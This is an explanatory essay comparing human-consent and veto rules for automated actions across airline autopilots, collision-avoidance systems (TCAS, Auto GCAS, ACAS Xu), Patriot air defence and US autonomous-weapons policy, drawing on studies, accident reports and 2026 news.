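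The evidence on automatic loading is mixed. In Olson's simulator study, automatic loading left pilots less aware of the aircraft's current state. They were less likely to notice when a clearance told them to "descend" to an altitude above them, and when the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some reacted late or tried to troubleshoot an autopilot that was working correctly. Hahn and Hansman's *Experimental Studies on the Effect of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* also tested pilots with clearances they should have refused, but its results suggest automatic programming may be better than manual. Hahn and Hansman think it frees pilots to consider what a clearance means for the rest of the flight.

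Their sample was small, but both results could be right. Olson suggests that automation can improve a pilot's grasp of the general route while weakening their knowledge of details such as the current altitude. A pilot who no longer types in each clearance might be quicker to spot a route that leads into a storm but slower to spot an impossible descent.

### From the cockpit to the control station

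A UAV operator faces the same difficulty when the screen describes a plan briefly and omits some of its effects. In the opening example, if the detour cancels a photograph or makes the UAV late for a strike, an operator who chooses "Accept detour" approves that too, even though the label mentions only the change of route.

With newer software, a single approval can cover much more. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system that turns one sentence in ordinary language into a reconnaissance mission for several UAVs. The software has to fill in everything the sentence leaves out, and any of these additions could be unexpected to the operator, like the deleted altitude limits.

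Three differences make it hard to apply the airline results directly: the crew, the training and the danger to the person deciding.

An airliner has two pilots, while one person may supervise several UAVs. However, Olson cites research in which the second crew member caught relatively few of the first one's mistakes, because both had a similar picture of the situation and the automation. A second UAV operator who looks at the same summary may therefore catch few additional errors. Working alone probably matters more for time, since a lone operator has nobody to take over other tasks during a difficult check.

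Training may matter more. The airline pilots knew their aircraft type and still missed conflicts, so there is little reason to expect better from people new to a UAV system, unless its plans are much simpler. In *LLM-Driven Self-Refinement for Embodied Drone Task Planning* (2025), people watched drones carry out tasks and corrected their plans in ordinary language. Experts in AI and drones could see when a plan broke a spatial limit. People without formal training in computing or robotics often suggested corrections that the drones could not physically make. Software that revised its own plans did better than the untrained group in every kind of task except path planning.

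UAV experiments often rely on novices, which limits what the experiments can add. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared four levels of automation in a simulated surveillance mission. More than half of the 41 participants had no experience with uncrewed aircraft. In the consent condition, the software had already selected "friendly" or "enemy" in a menu when the participant opened the item, and the participant only had to confirm or change it. Approving a label is much simpler than approving a descent or a route, because the only consequence is what appears on the screen.

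The last difference is that an airline pilot could die in a crash, while a UAV operator is in no personal danger. Higher stakes can make people check more carefully. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* reports an experiment in which participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with the help of an imperfect decision aid. When more money depended on a decision, they were more likely to verify the advice and to reject it when it was wrong. A UAV operator might therefore check less than an airline pilot. But losing a small payment is very different from dying, and a UAV operator may feel strongly responsible for people on the ground.

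Physical distance also removes a late warning. A pilot on board may feel an unexpected climb, but a UAV operator sees it only as a changing number or symbol, possibly on the display for an aircraft they are not watching.

### Repairing consent with a better display

Defenders of consent can argue that these failures come from poor displays rather than from requiring consent. Olson largely agrees, and quotes the view that the problem is inappropriate feedback and interaction, not too much automation. He recommends showing why the system is acting as well as what it is doing, announcing changes before they happen, and using colour or sound to draw attention to them. Where pilots must combine several numbers, he recommends a picture, such as a side view of the planned descent. Hahn and Hansman suggest combining text and graphics, since each has advantages the other lacks.

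A better display can be worth as much as a change of rule. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and that the operator answers 80% of all proposals in time under either rule. The operator approves every right proposal they answer. These numbers are invented:

| Share of wrong proposals the operator recognizes | Wrong actions under consent | Wrong actions under exception |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30 | 40 |
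| 50% | 20 | 30 |

Switching from management by exception to management by consent prevents ten wrong actions, but it also blocks the 190 right proposals that nobody answers. A display that raises the detection rate from 25% to 50% also prevents ten wrong actions, without blocking those proposals.

Research on automation transparency examines whether displays can deliver such a gain. Automation transparency means showing people how a system reached its advice and what outcome it predicts. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a common model with three levels. The first shows the system's goals and proposed action, the second its reasoning, and the third the projected outcome and how uncertain it is. A warning about deleted altitude limits would belong to the third level.

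*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, about half of them on military tasks. When people responded to a machine's proposals, transparency tended to improve their performance and situation awareness without adding to their workload. The results varied with the task and with how well designers had built the extra information into the main display.

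A group at the University of Western Australia has since run a series of experiments on a task closer to UAV supervision, in which a decision aid recommends one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports one in which the aid was right 75% of the time. With low transparency, participants saw how the aid had rated the importance of each vehicle's capabilities, such as fuel consumption. With high transparency, they also saw how it had made its calculations. The extra information helped participants accept good advice and reject bad advice more accurately, and they made correct decisions faster. Showing the aid's confidence in each recommendation did not improve accuracy.

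Not every study has found this benefit. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 73 students each completed 150 missions. Greater transparency made them faster but no more accurate. Letting them choose how much information to see did not help either, although they asked for more on 41% of missions, particularly those they found difficult. When the researchers combined the results of their experiments that used this task, transparency did improve accuracy, so the effect is probably real but modest. The earlier studies had put it at about 0.43 standard deviations, small to medium by the usual convention.

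Explanations can also discourage people from checking. In the experiment that varied the money at stake, participants could verify the aid's advice with a calculator for a small charge. Those given a more transparent aid used the calculator less, but their decisions were no more accurate. They may have relied on the explanation instead of checking. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* cites work in which transparency made people less accurate because they became more inclined to agree with the advice. A designer who adds an explanation to a weapon-release request should therefore measure whether operators still look at the target picture.

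Withholding the recommendation so that people think for themselves may not solve the problem. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that participants decided faster and more accurately with a recommendation than without one. Participants seemed to examine the additional information more closely when they had no recommendation, but this information improved their decisions only when they had one.

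A short window leaves little time to read information on the screen. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the aid's advice, and they detected fewer of its errors when they had 12. Previews may take even longer to use. The NASA pilots who could try out a manoeuvre before sending it took more than 20 seconds to touch the controls after a caution alert. A plan preview therefore suits decisions that the software can foresee, and it needs to appear early.

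These experiments also posed a different problem from the runway change. Participants had to decide which of two vehicles was better, and the explanation helped them compare. The Boeing pilot had chosen the right runway and needed to know what else had changed. An explanation of why the computer chose its path would not necessarily have mentioned the missing limits.

A more direct remedy is to list every difference between the new plan and the old one. The detour request could read: "New route avoids radar. Arrival 90 seconds later. Photograph 7 removed. Minimum altitude removed on the last leg." The operator would not have to predict the side effects or search for them. But a long list would bring back the clutter that hid errors from the airline pilots. *UAVs Meet Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of UAVs that plan for themselves, calls for dashboards that are minimalistic yet informative. The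 software would have to put the most important changes first, which would require information about the operator's priorities.

Olson and Sarter's method would be a good way to test such a list. Experimenters could plant unrequested changes in some plans and count how many operators approve them with and without the list, at several time limits. *UAV-SwarmAgent* lists a user study of planning time, workload and error detection among its next steps. The most important plans to include in that study would be those that do more than the operator asked.

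## Collision-avoidance systems in service

The airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment had to judge clearances that could have hidden effects. A collision-avoidance system asks for something simpler, usually a climb, a descent or a turn, and only when it calculates that a collision is close. These systems differ in what happens if the pilot does nothing:

| System | Aircraft | If the pilot does nothing | What the pilot can do |
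|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II, flown by hand | airliners | the aircraft keeps its course | fly the advisory |
| TCAS II linked to the autopilot | many Airbus airliners | the autopilot flies the advisory | take over at any time |
| Auto GCAS | F-16 and F-35 fighters | the aircraft pulls up just before it is too late | override the system |
| ACAS Xu with automatic response | large UAVs | the UAV flies the advisory | override the response |

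### An instruction that only the pilot can carry out

TCAS II sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate when each aircraft will be closest. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a first alert typically comes 20 to 48 seconds before that moment and prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger remains, a resolution advisory follows, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. When both aircraft have the system, the two units exchange messages so that one does not climb into the other.

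The pilot must disconnect the autopilot and start the manoeuvre within the five-second standard described earlier. The advisory overrides instructions from air traffic control, and the pilot may disregard it only if following it would endanger the aircraft. Stall and ground-proximity warnings take priority over the advisory.

The rules give the pilot almost no choice about following a TCAS II advisory, but if the pilot does nothing, there is no avoidance manoeuvre, as under management by consent. The pilot also has to fly the manoeuvre instead of just approving it, which puts TCAS II at level 4 on the ten-level scale. Its service record therefore shows how often a required human action comes in time.

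### How often pilots comply

*TCAS Operational Performance Assessment in the U.S. National Airspace* (Olson and Olszta, 2010) describes a US programme that matches the advisories aircraft transmit to the ground with radar data. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) gives the compliance rates from this programme as 41% for climb advisories and 59% for descend advisories, and adds a much larger US sample. For Europe, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) uses a year of radar recordings.

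| Study | What counted as compliance | Climb | Descend | All advisories studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and Olszta, US | similar to the next row | 41% | 59% | – |
| Londner and Moss, US, 80,955 encounters | at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 s | 44% | 77% | 56% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, Europe | close to the full required rate at 8 s | 30% | 34% | 55%, including instructions to level off |

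The European figures for climbs and descents look worse partly because the definition of compliance was stricter. A climb advisory specifies a rate of 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who climbed at 500 feet per minute would have complied under the US definition, but would usually have counted as responding too weakly in Europe. Weak responses made up another 41% of climbs and 35% of descents, so about 70% of the European pilots at least moved the aircraft in the right direction.

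The scoring method can change the measured compliance rate even when the recordings are the same. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, first reported that pilots had followed only 38% of advisories. That method checked the vertical speed after eight seconds without allowing for the time an aircraft needs to change it. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS issues a level-off advisory, and the pilot reacts in five seconds and levels off at the standard quarter of a g, it is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute after eight seconds. The first method would count this correct response as a failure, but the revised method, which gave 55%, counts it as a success.

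Pilots in the US sample complied with 29% of advisories that told them to reverse a climb or descent, compared with about 71% of other advisories. EUROCONTROL lists other reasons for wrong responses, including misreading the display, obeying the controller instead, and relying on sight of the other aircraft. Relying on sight can fail because the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, or the other aircraft may be about to manoeuvre too. Advisories are also rare. In the European data there was one per 7,250 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would see one about every ten years.

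Ignoring an advisory is not always dangerous. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of US advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated in altitude. If pilots ignored only the unnecessary advisories, low compliance would matter little. To test how compliance affects safety, Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million close encounters. The calculated collision risk was higher when a pilot's chance of following a climb or descend advisory depended on the circumstances than when every pilot had the same average chance. The average had overstated compliance in the encounters where complying would have helped most. However, the response rates came from everyday encounters, most of them safe, and pilots in real danger might respond more often.

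The European recordings suggest the same pattern, but they include few close encounters. For climb and descend advisories combined, the aircraft passed an average of about 460 feet apart vertically in the seven cases where the pilot followed the advisory, and about 280 feet apart in the 26 cases where the pilot did not respond. In the two cases where the pilot did the opposite, they passed 129 and 69 feet apart. Nobody knows how close the same aircraft would have come without TCAS, so these figures cannot show how many collisions it prevented.

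### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who did not know about the advisories and repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended, and about half a minute later they collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board both.

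If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would probably have passed safely below it. The aircraft collided only because the Boeing's crew followed their advisory and the Tupolev's crew did the opposite of theirs. EUROCONTROL warns that manoeuvring opposite to an advisory can be riskier than having no collision-avoidance system, because each system selects its manoeuvre on the assumption that the other aircraft will cooperate.

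Procedures at the time did not make clear enough which instruction took priority. Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) explains that crews had reacted inconsistently without a clear, shared procedure, so international and national authorities gave TCAS priority over controllers. The rule is now explicit in guidance such as the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025), which states that pilots must obey advisories immediately, even if they contradict air traffic control. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path.

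The accident also complicates the usual case for a veto. In the detour example, an operator who wrongly refuses harms only their own UAV. But if two aircraft have coordinated complementary manoeuvres, a pilot who reverses one also makes the other dangerous, so flying the opposite manoeuvre is a very different kind of override from stopping one.

### Autopilots that fly the advisory

Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot. The first alert arms it, and if a resolution advisory follows, the autopilot climbs, descends or levels off as instructed. When the danger has passed, the aircraft returns to its selected altitude. The crew can take over at any time, so this is management by exception, although there is no countdown before the manoeuvre starts.

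The manoeuvre must start within three seconds at 0.15 g, four seconds at 0.20 g or five seconds at 0.25 g. An earlier start permits a gentler manoeuvre. The autopilot also targets a vertical speed only 200 feet per minute inside the range that TCAS specifies, which avoids excessive climbs and descents that can bring the aircraft close to a third one.

*Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, an article in Airbus's safety magazine *Safety First*, reports that A350 and A380 crews left the autopilot on for 91% of advisories in a sample of more than 130,000 flights. This figure is not directly comparable with the 55% compliance rate because it measures autopilot use, not whether the aircraft followed the advisory. Some crews in the remaining 9% may have flown the advisory correctly by hand, and the article does not report how accurately the autopilot flew the other 91%. Long-haul aircraft receive about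 one advisory per 1,050 flights, so 130,000 flights would produce only about 124 advisories.

A better comparison would use aircraft of the same type with and without the function. There are probably enough of both, since about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft had it switched on in September 2021.

SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a report from the European air-traffic research programme, proposes extending automatic following to all aircraft with TCAS, because pilots' responses often differ from those the system was designed around. Automatic following may not help with every advisory, however. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) tested airline pilots in a simulator with busy traffic arriving at Dallas–Fort Worth. Pilots complied fully in 68% of runs. Automatic following raised full compliance overall but greatly reduced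 compliance with "crossing climbs", which take the aircraft up through the other aircraft's altitude. The pilots may have intervened because the autopilot seemed to be taking them towards the danger, though that is a guess.

Airbus also tries to prevent unnecessary advisories. TCAS has no information that an autopilot is about to level off, so it may react to two aircraft that are climbing and descending quickly towards adjacent assigned altitudes. Instructions to level off made up 64% of first advisories in the European data. Another Airbus function slows the climb or descent after the first alert, which often removes the need for an advisory.

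### Waiting until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, stops fighter pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Some of these pilots are disoriented or looking at something else, and others have lost consciousness in a hard turn.

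Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system works:

1. It combines the aircraft's position and performance with a stored map of the terrain.
2. It keeps calculating whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground.
3. At the last moment when a recovery is still possible, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

The pilot doesn't have to approve anything but can override the system.

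In a simplified example, a fighter dives at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, losing 100 metres of height each second. It takes one second to roll level and loses 100 metres doing so. A 5 g pull-up then follows a curve with a radius of about one kilometre and loses another 137 metres. Without any safety margin, the system must start the recovery 237 metres above the ground, 2.4 seconds before impact.

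If the system had to ask the pilot before acting and allow three seconds for an answer, it would have to ask at 537 metres. Pilots on low-level training flights often dive below that height on purpose and pull out by themselves, so the system would interrupt many of them.

Waiting therefore raises p, the probability in the earlier model that the proposed action is right, and does no harm until the last safe moment. A dive at 537 metres may be deliberate, but a pilot who has not begun to recover by 237 metres is almost certainly in trouble. The whole dive also serves as a veto window, although no countdown appears. A pilot who pulls up in time cancels the automatic action without reading a message or pressing a button.

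In a steep, fast dive, the last moment to recover can come at a considerable height. Popular Science reports on two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart. In one case, the system took over at about 2,600 feet.

TCAS has to issue advisories earlier than an automatic system would because it must allow time for the pilot to react. If it were linked to an autopilot, designers could set it to issue advisories later, which could reduce unnecessary ones, but only if every aircraft using the later timing responded automatically.

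### Counting the saves

The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014, and the F-35 followed in 2019. Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that Auto GCAS was still in service in May 2026.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Neither count is dated, and Lockheed Martin's page still describes the system's June 2019 introduction on the F-35 as a plan, so the total by late 2026 may well be higher.

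Crediting Auto GCAS with a save requires judging what would have happened without it. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious and the aircraft was diving at the ground, but harder when a distracted pilot might have looked up a second later and recovered. No similar group of pilots flew the same missions without the system, and a before-and-after comparison would also reflect changes in training, missions and flying hours. The laboratory's estimate that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes is therefore not a measured reduction in accidents.

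Neither count comes with a figure for unwanted activations. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that operates many of its fighters, states that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. This is a design requirement and does not show how often the system meets it. To work that out, an investigator would need the number of times the system pulled up when the pilot was already recovering or when the stored terrain data was wrong, and the total hours flown.

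### Systems for uncrewed aircraft

A UAV has no pilot on board to look out for traffic, so it needs a detect-and-avoid system. ACAS Xu, the system in NASA's one-click consent test, provides both early detect-and-avoid alerts and resolution advisories. It can use radar to avoid aircraft without transponders.

The technical standards allow the remote pilot to fly the advisories or the manufacturer to add an automatic response, which can also return the UAV to its course afterwards. The detect-and-avoid standards set the requirements for this response, including an option for the pilot to override it. Rorie (2023) notes that the US standard makes even the collision-avoidance part of a detect-and-avoid system optional for operators.

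EUROCONTROL's general description of detect and avoid allows more automatic action. If the remote pilot does not respond to a collision alert, the system starts the manoeuvre itself. It then informs the pilot and, if possible, air traffic control, and it ends the manoeuvre if the pilot orders it to. This protects the UAV when the radio link fails and the pilot cannot approve a manoeuvre. But the pilot also cannot order a stop over a failed link, so the automatic manoeuvre has to be safe to complete without supervision.

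ACAS Xu exchanges its intended manoeuvre with other suitably equipped aircraft, as TCAS II does. The Überlingen problem could therefore recur if a remote pilot overrides a climb and orders a descent while the other aircraft is still responding to the planned climb. A control station could reduce this risk by letting the pilot stop the manoeuvre but blocking commands in the opposite direction until the danger has passed.

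ACAS sXu, a version for small UAVs, assumes that the UAV will normally respond automatically. The UAV should begin to manoeuvre within one second, whereas the designers allow 5 to 10 seconds for a remote pilot's first response. ACAS sXu does not coordinate with TCAS II, which cannot detect these UAVs because they carry no transponder, so the small UAV has to do all the avoiding. A separate US standard, ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023), covers UAVs up to 25 feet across that fly below 100 knots in lower-risk airspace.

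Technical standards alone do not oblige anyone to carry the equipment. According to GlobalSpec, a supplier of engineering standards, US flight rules require pilots to see and avoid other traffic, so UAV operators need another way to comply. Some use ground observers or a second aircraft that follows the UAV. In April 2025, EUROCONTROL wrote that regulators had not yet published a decision on operating detect-and-avoid systems, and that ACAS Xu was not approved for European airspace. An operator in 2026 would need to check whether the relevant authority has since decided, and whether it requires, permits or forbids an automatic response.

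### Why these systems can act without asking

Collision avoidance suits management by exception partly because software can identify the danger from positions, speeds and a map of the ground. It does not have to determine whether an aircraft is friendly or whether a target is still valid. The manoeuvre is also short, with an average advisory of 25 seconds in the European data, and a correct response usually takes an aircraft only a few hundred feet from its assigned altitude.

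A needless manoeuvre therefore does little harm compared with a collision. Suppose a needless climb does one unit of harm and avoiding a collision prevents 10,000. Under the earlier break-even formula, p = H/(H+B), acting is worthwhile if just one advisory in 10,000 is right. So TCAS can be useful even though about half of its advisories come when the aircraft are already safely separated in altitude.

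False alarms still matter because they can lead people to switch a system off. Pilots might disable Auto GCAS, for example, if it regularly took control during normal flying. Some airliners already fly without full TCAS protection. In a 14-day European sample, 0.6% of airline flights had resolution advisories switched off and another 1.4% had no working TCAS, although Michalski and Drozdowski attribute most of the first group to mistakes in selecting the mode.

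Acting needlessly can also be more disruptive in some situations. Aircraft approaching parallel runways fly close together by design, and a pilot who follows a climb advisory must abandon the landing. US pilots complied with 45% of climb and descend advisories on such approaches, and with only 7% of those to reverse vertical direction. An autopilot that followed every such advisory would cause many needless go-arounds. For runways at least 3,000 feet apart, designers have created a special mode, ACAS Xo, that can suppress the unwanted advisories.

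## Weapons with an approval step or a veto

Firing a missile needlessly can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, a much worse outcome than moving an airliner a few hundred feet in a needless climb. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes the US Army's Patriot air-defence system as having a semi-automatic mode, which uses management by consent, and an automatic mode, which uses management by exception. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

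John Hawley is an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and similar systems. The Army asked his laboratory to investigate after Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people.

### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a radar symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. Patriot sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

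Several safeguards had already failed:

- Patriot's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's descent matched them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure.
- The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode.
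- The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

The Cove, an Australian Army website, adds that three minutes passed between the misclassification and the Tornado's destruction. The Tornado was one of a pair, and the other aircraft's identification equipment worked. A crew with the full air picture might have noticed that the aircraft misclassified as a missile was flying home beside a friendly one.

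It is unclear which firing mode the battery used. The British summary says that the crew launched the missile, which suggests consent, but it does not name the mode. It calls the battery "autonomous" only because it was operating apart from its headquarters. Hawley, however, traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic". The crew therefore either approved a bad shot or failed to veto one, and in either case they would have had the same false symbol and missing reply.

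The British inquiry found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

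Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. A display showing the last safe moment to fire could have helped the crew use the time they had. Auto GCAS similarly becomes more accurate by delaying its pull-up.

### An order to get ready that fired a missile

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. This created an improvised form of consent, since somebody had to return a launcher to "ready" before it could engage. Hawley explains how it failed on 2 April:

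1. Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, because of radar interference.
2. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare for an engagement.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired once it was ready.
4. The interceptor's own seeker looked for the ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot was killed.

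The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what the order would do. One command served both to prepare a launcher and to release its weapon, so the director could consent without meaning to. The two control stations in the opening section have a similar flaw, because their buttons are identical but their default actions differ.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official account of US Central Command, which ran the war, and this account is somewhat different. In it, two batteries and a command centre all identified the aircraft as a missile, and each report reinforced the others. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley considers the "ready" order to be in effect an order to engage, so both accounts may describe the same order and differ only over what the director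 intended.

The agreement between the batteries may also have been weaker evidence than it seemed. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software's role in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. If that happened here, the second battery's report was not independent evidence.

Neither account gives the number of seconds the director had. An operator could still have prevented the death by aborting the interceptor in flight. An Army board concluded that there was enough evidence to justify an abort and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley thought this conclusion was hindsight, since the crew probably still believed they were shooting at a missile. Central Command decided against disciplinary action. The approval step failed because the director did not realize what the order would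 do, and nobody saw a reason to use the veto after launch.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of these engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, including the two shootdowns, so nine of the 11 (82%) were right. By the earlier break-even formula, firing without a check at that level of reliability is worthwhile if a wrong shot does less than 4.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. Stopping a missile aimed at a crowded base could easily meet that condition, so the shootdowns alone do not prove that automatic firing was the worse choice. But there were only nine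 missiles in 30 days, so operators would rarely have faced a queue, and requiring consent might have prevented few interceptions if they could answer each request in time.

The 82% also depends on how many friendly aircraft and enemy missiles were in the sky. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties. This rate is low, but friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, 99.8% of its engagements would have been correct. The same software can therefore be reliable enough to fire without a human check during a mass attack, but not when there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

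Patriot's automatic mode was designed for the first situation. Its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks near-complete automation was reasonable for Safeguard but did not suit the lower, more crowded airspace that Patriot defends. The Army originally instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in combat against Iraqi Scud missiles during the 1991 Gulf War, and its apparent success made the Army too confident in it.

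### Restoring consent after the shootdowns

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before such a request can be answered. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft, but Iraq launched no more missiles for it to stop, so the war did not show how much the restriction would have weakened missile defence.

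*Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, describes a feature the Army later added called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Weapon Safe replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby, so an order to prepare a launcher no longer had to serve as permission to fire as well.

The new control did not solve the problem of judgement. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. The Army had added false alarms to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but had not made the training much longer. Crew members also moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient.

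### The US rule on autonomous weapons

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classifies weapons by who selects the target:

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Closest approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | an operator selects individual targets or specific groups of targets | consent |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | the weapon does, but an operator can step in and stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage | exception |
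| Other autonomous | the weapon does, without further operator input once activated | neither |

Semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons correspond only loosely to management by consent and management by exception. A missile that homes in on its target after launch can count as semi-autonomous if an operator selected that target, even if nobody can call the missile back. The definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that an operator be able to intervene, but it sets no minimum time for a veto.

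All these weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Autonomous weapons normally also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from this approval if they defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, in which many threats arrive at once. It has a similar exemption for defending deployed uncrewed vehicles. Both exemptions apply only to weapons that target equipment, such as missiles and drones, not people.

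The policy therefore does not ban weapons that fire without approval. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, as saying that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

A revision may already have changed these terms. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that required the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the deadline as 90 days, which would have been 3 September. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, still cited the 2023 version on 16 September, but there could be a later or unpublished revision. A developer relying on the exemptions should therefore first check which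 version is in force.

Human approval also became the subject of a commercial dispute. Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

### Armed drones in 2025 and 2026

A person can approve an armed drone's attack before launch, when the drone finds a target, or just before it strikes, and these are very different kinds of consent. Suppose an operator marks a truck on a video feed, and the drone then flies the last 500 metres by itself at 25 metres per second, which takes 20 seconds. Under the directive this is a semi-autonomous attack, because the operator chose the truck. But if a civilian car pulls up beside the truck after 10 seconds, the approval is out of date, and the operator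 can protect the car only by calling off the strike. If the radio link has failed, the drone can receive neither an approval nor a veto.

The public evidence from 2026 covers the speed of targeting better than it covers these details. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) reports that the US military used the Maven Smart System in its war with Iran that year. Maven, built by Palantir and running Anthropic's Claude, helped generate and prioritize targets much faster than was possible a few years earlier. Although Maven was used in combat, it is software that advises people before a strike, not a drone that waits for permission to fire. For Ukraine and Russia, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes software for coordinating uncrewed systems as already in the field. Neither example shows how carefully people check individual strikes.

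Oliverio reports that the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional human rights hearing on 16 September 2026, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person making the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation. She also doubted whether someone supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time. Her testimony is expert opinion and doesn't provide a measured error rate, but it fits what the simulator experiments found about overloaded operators.

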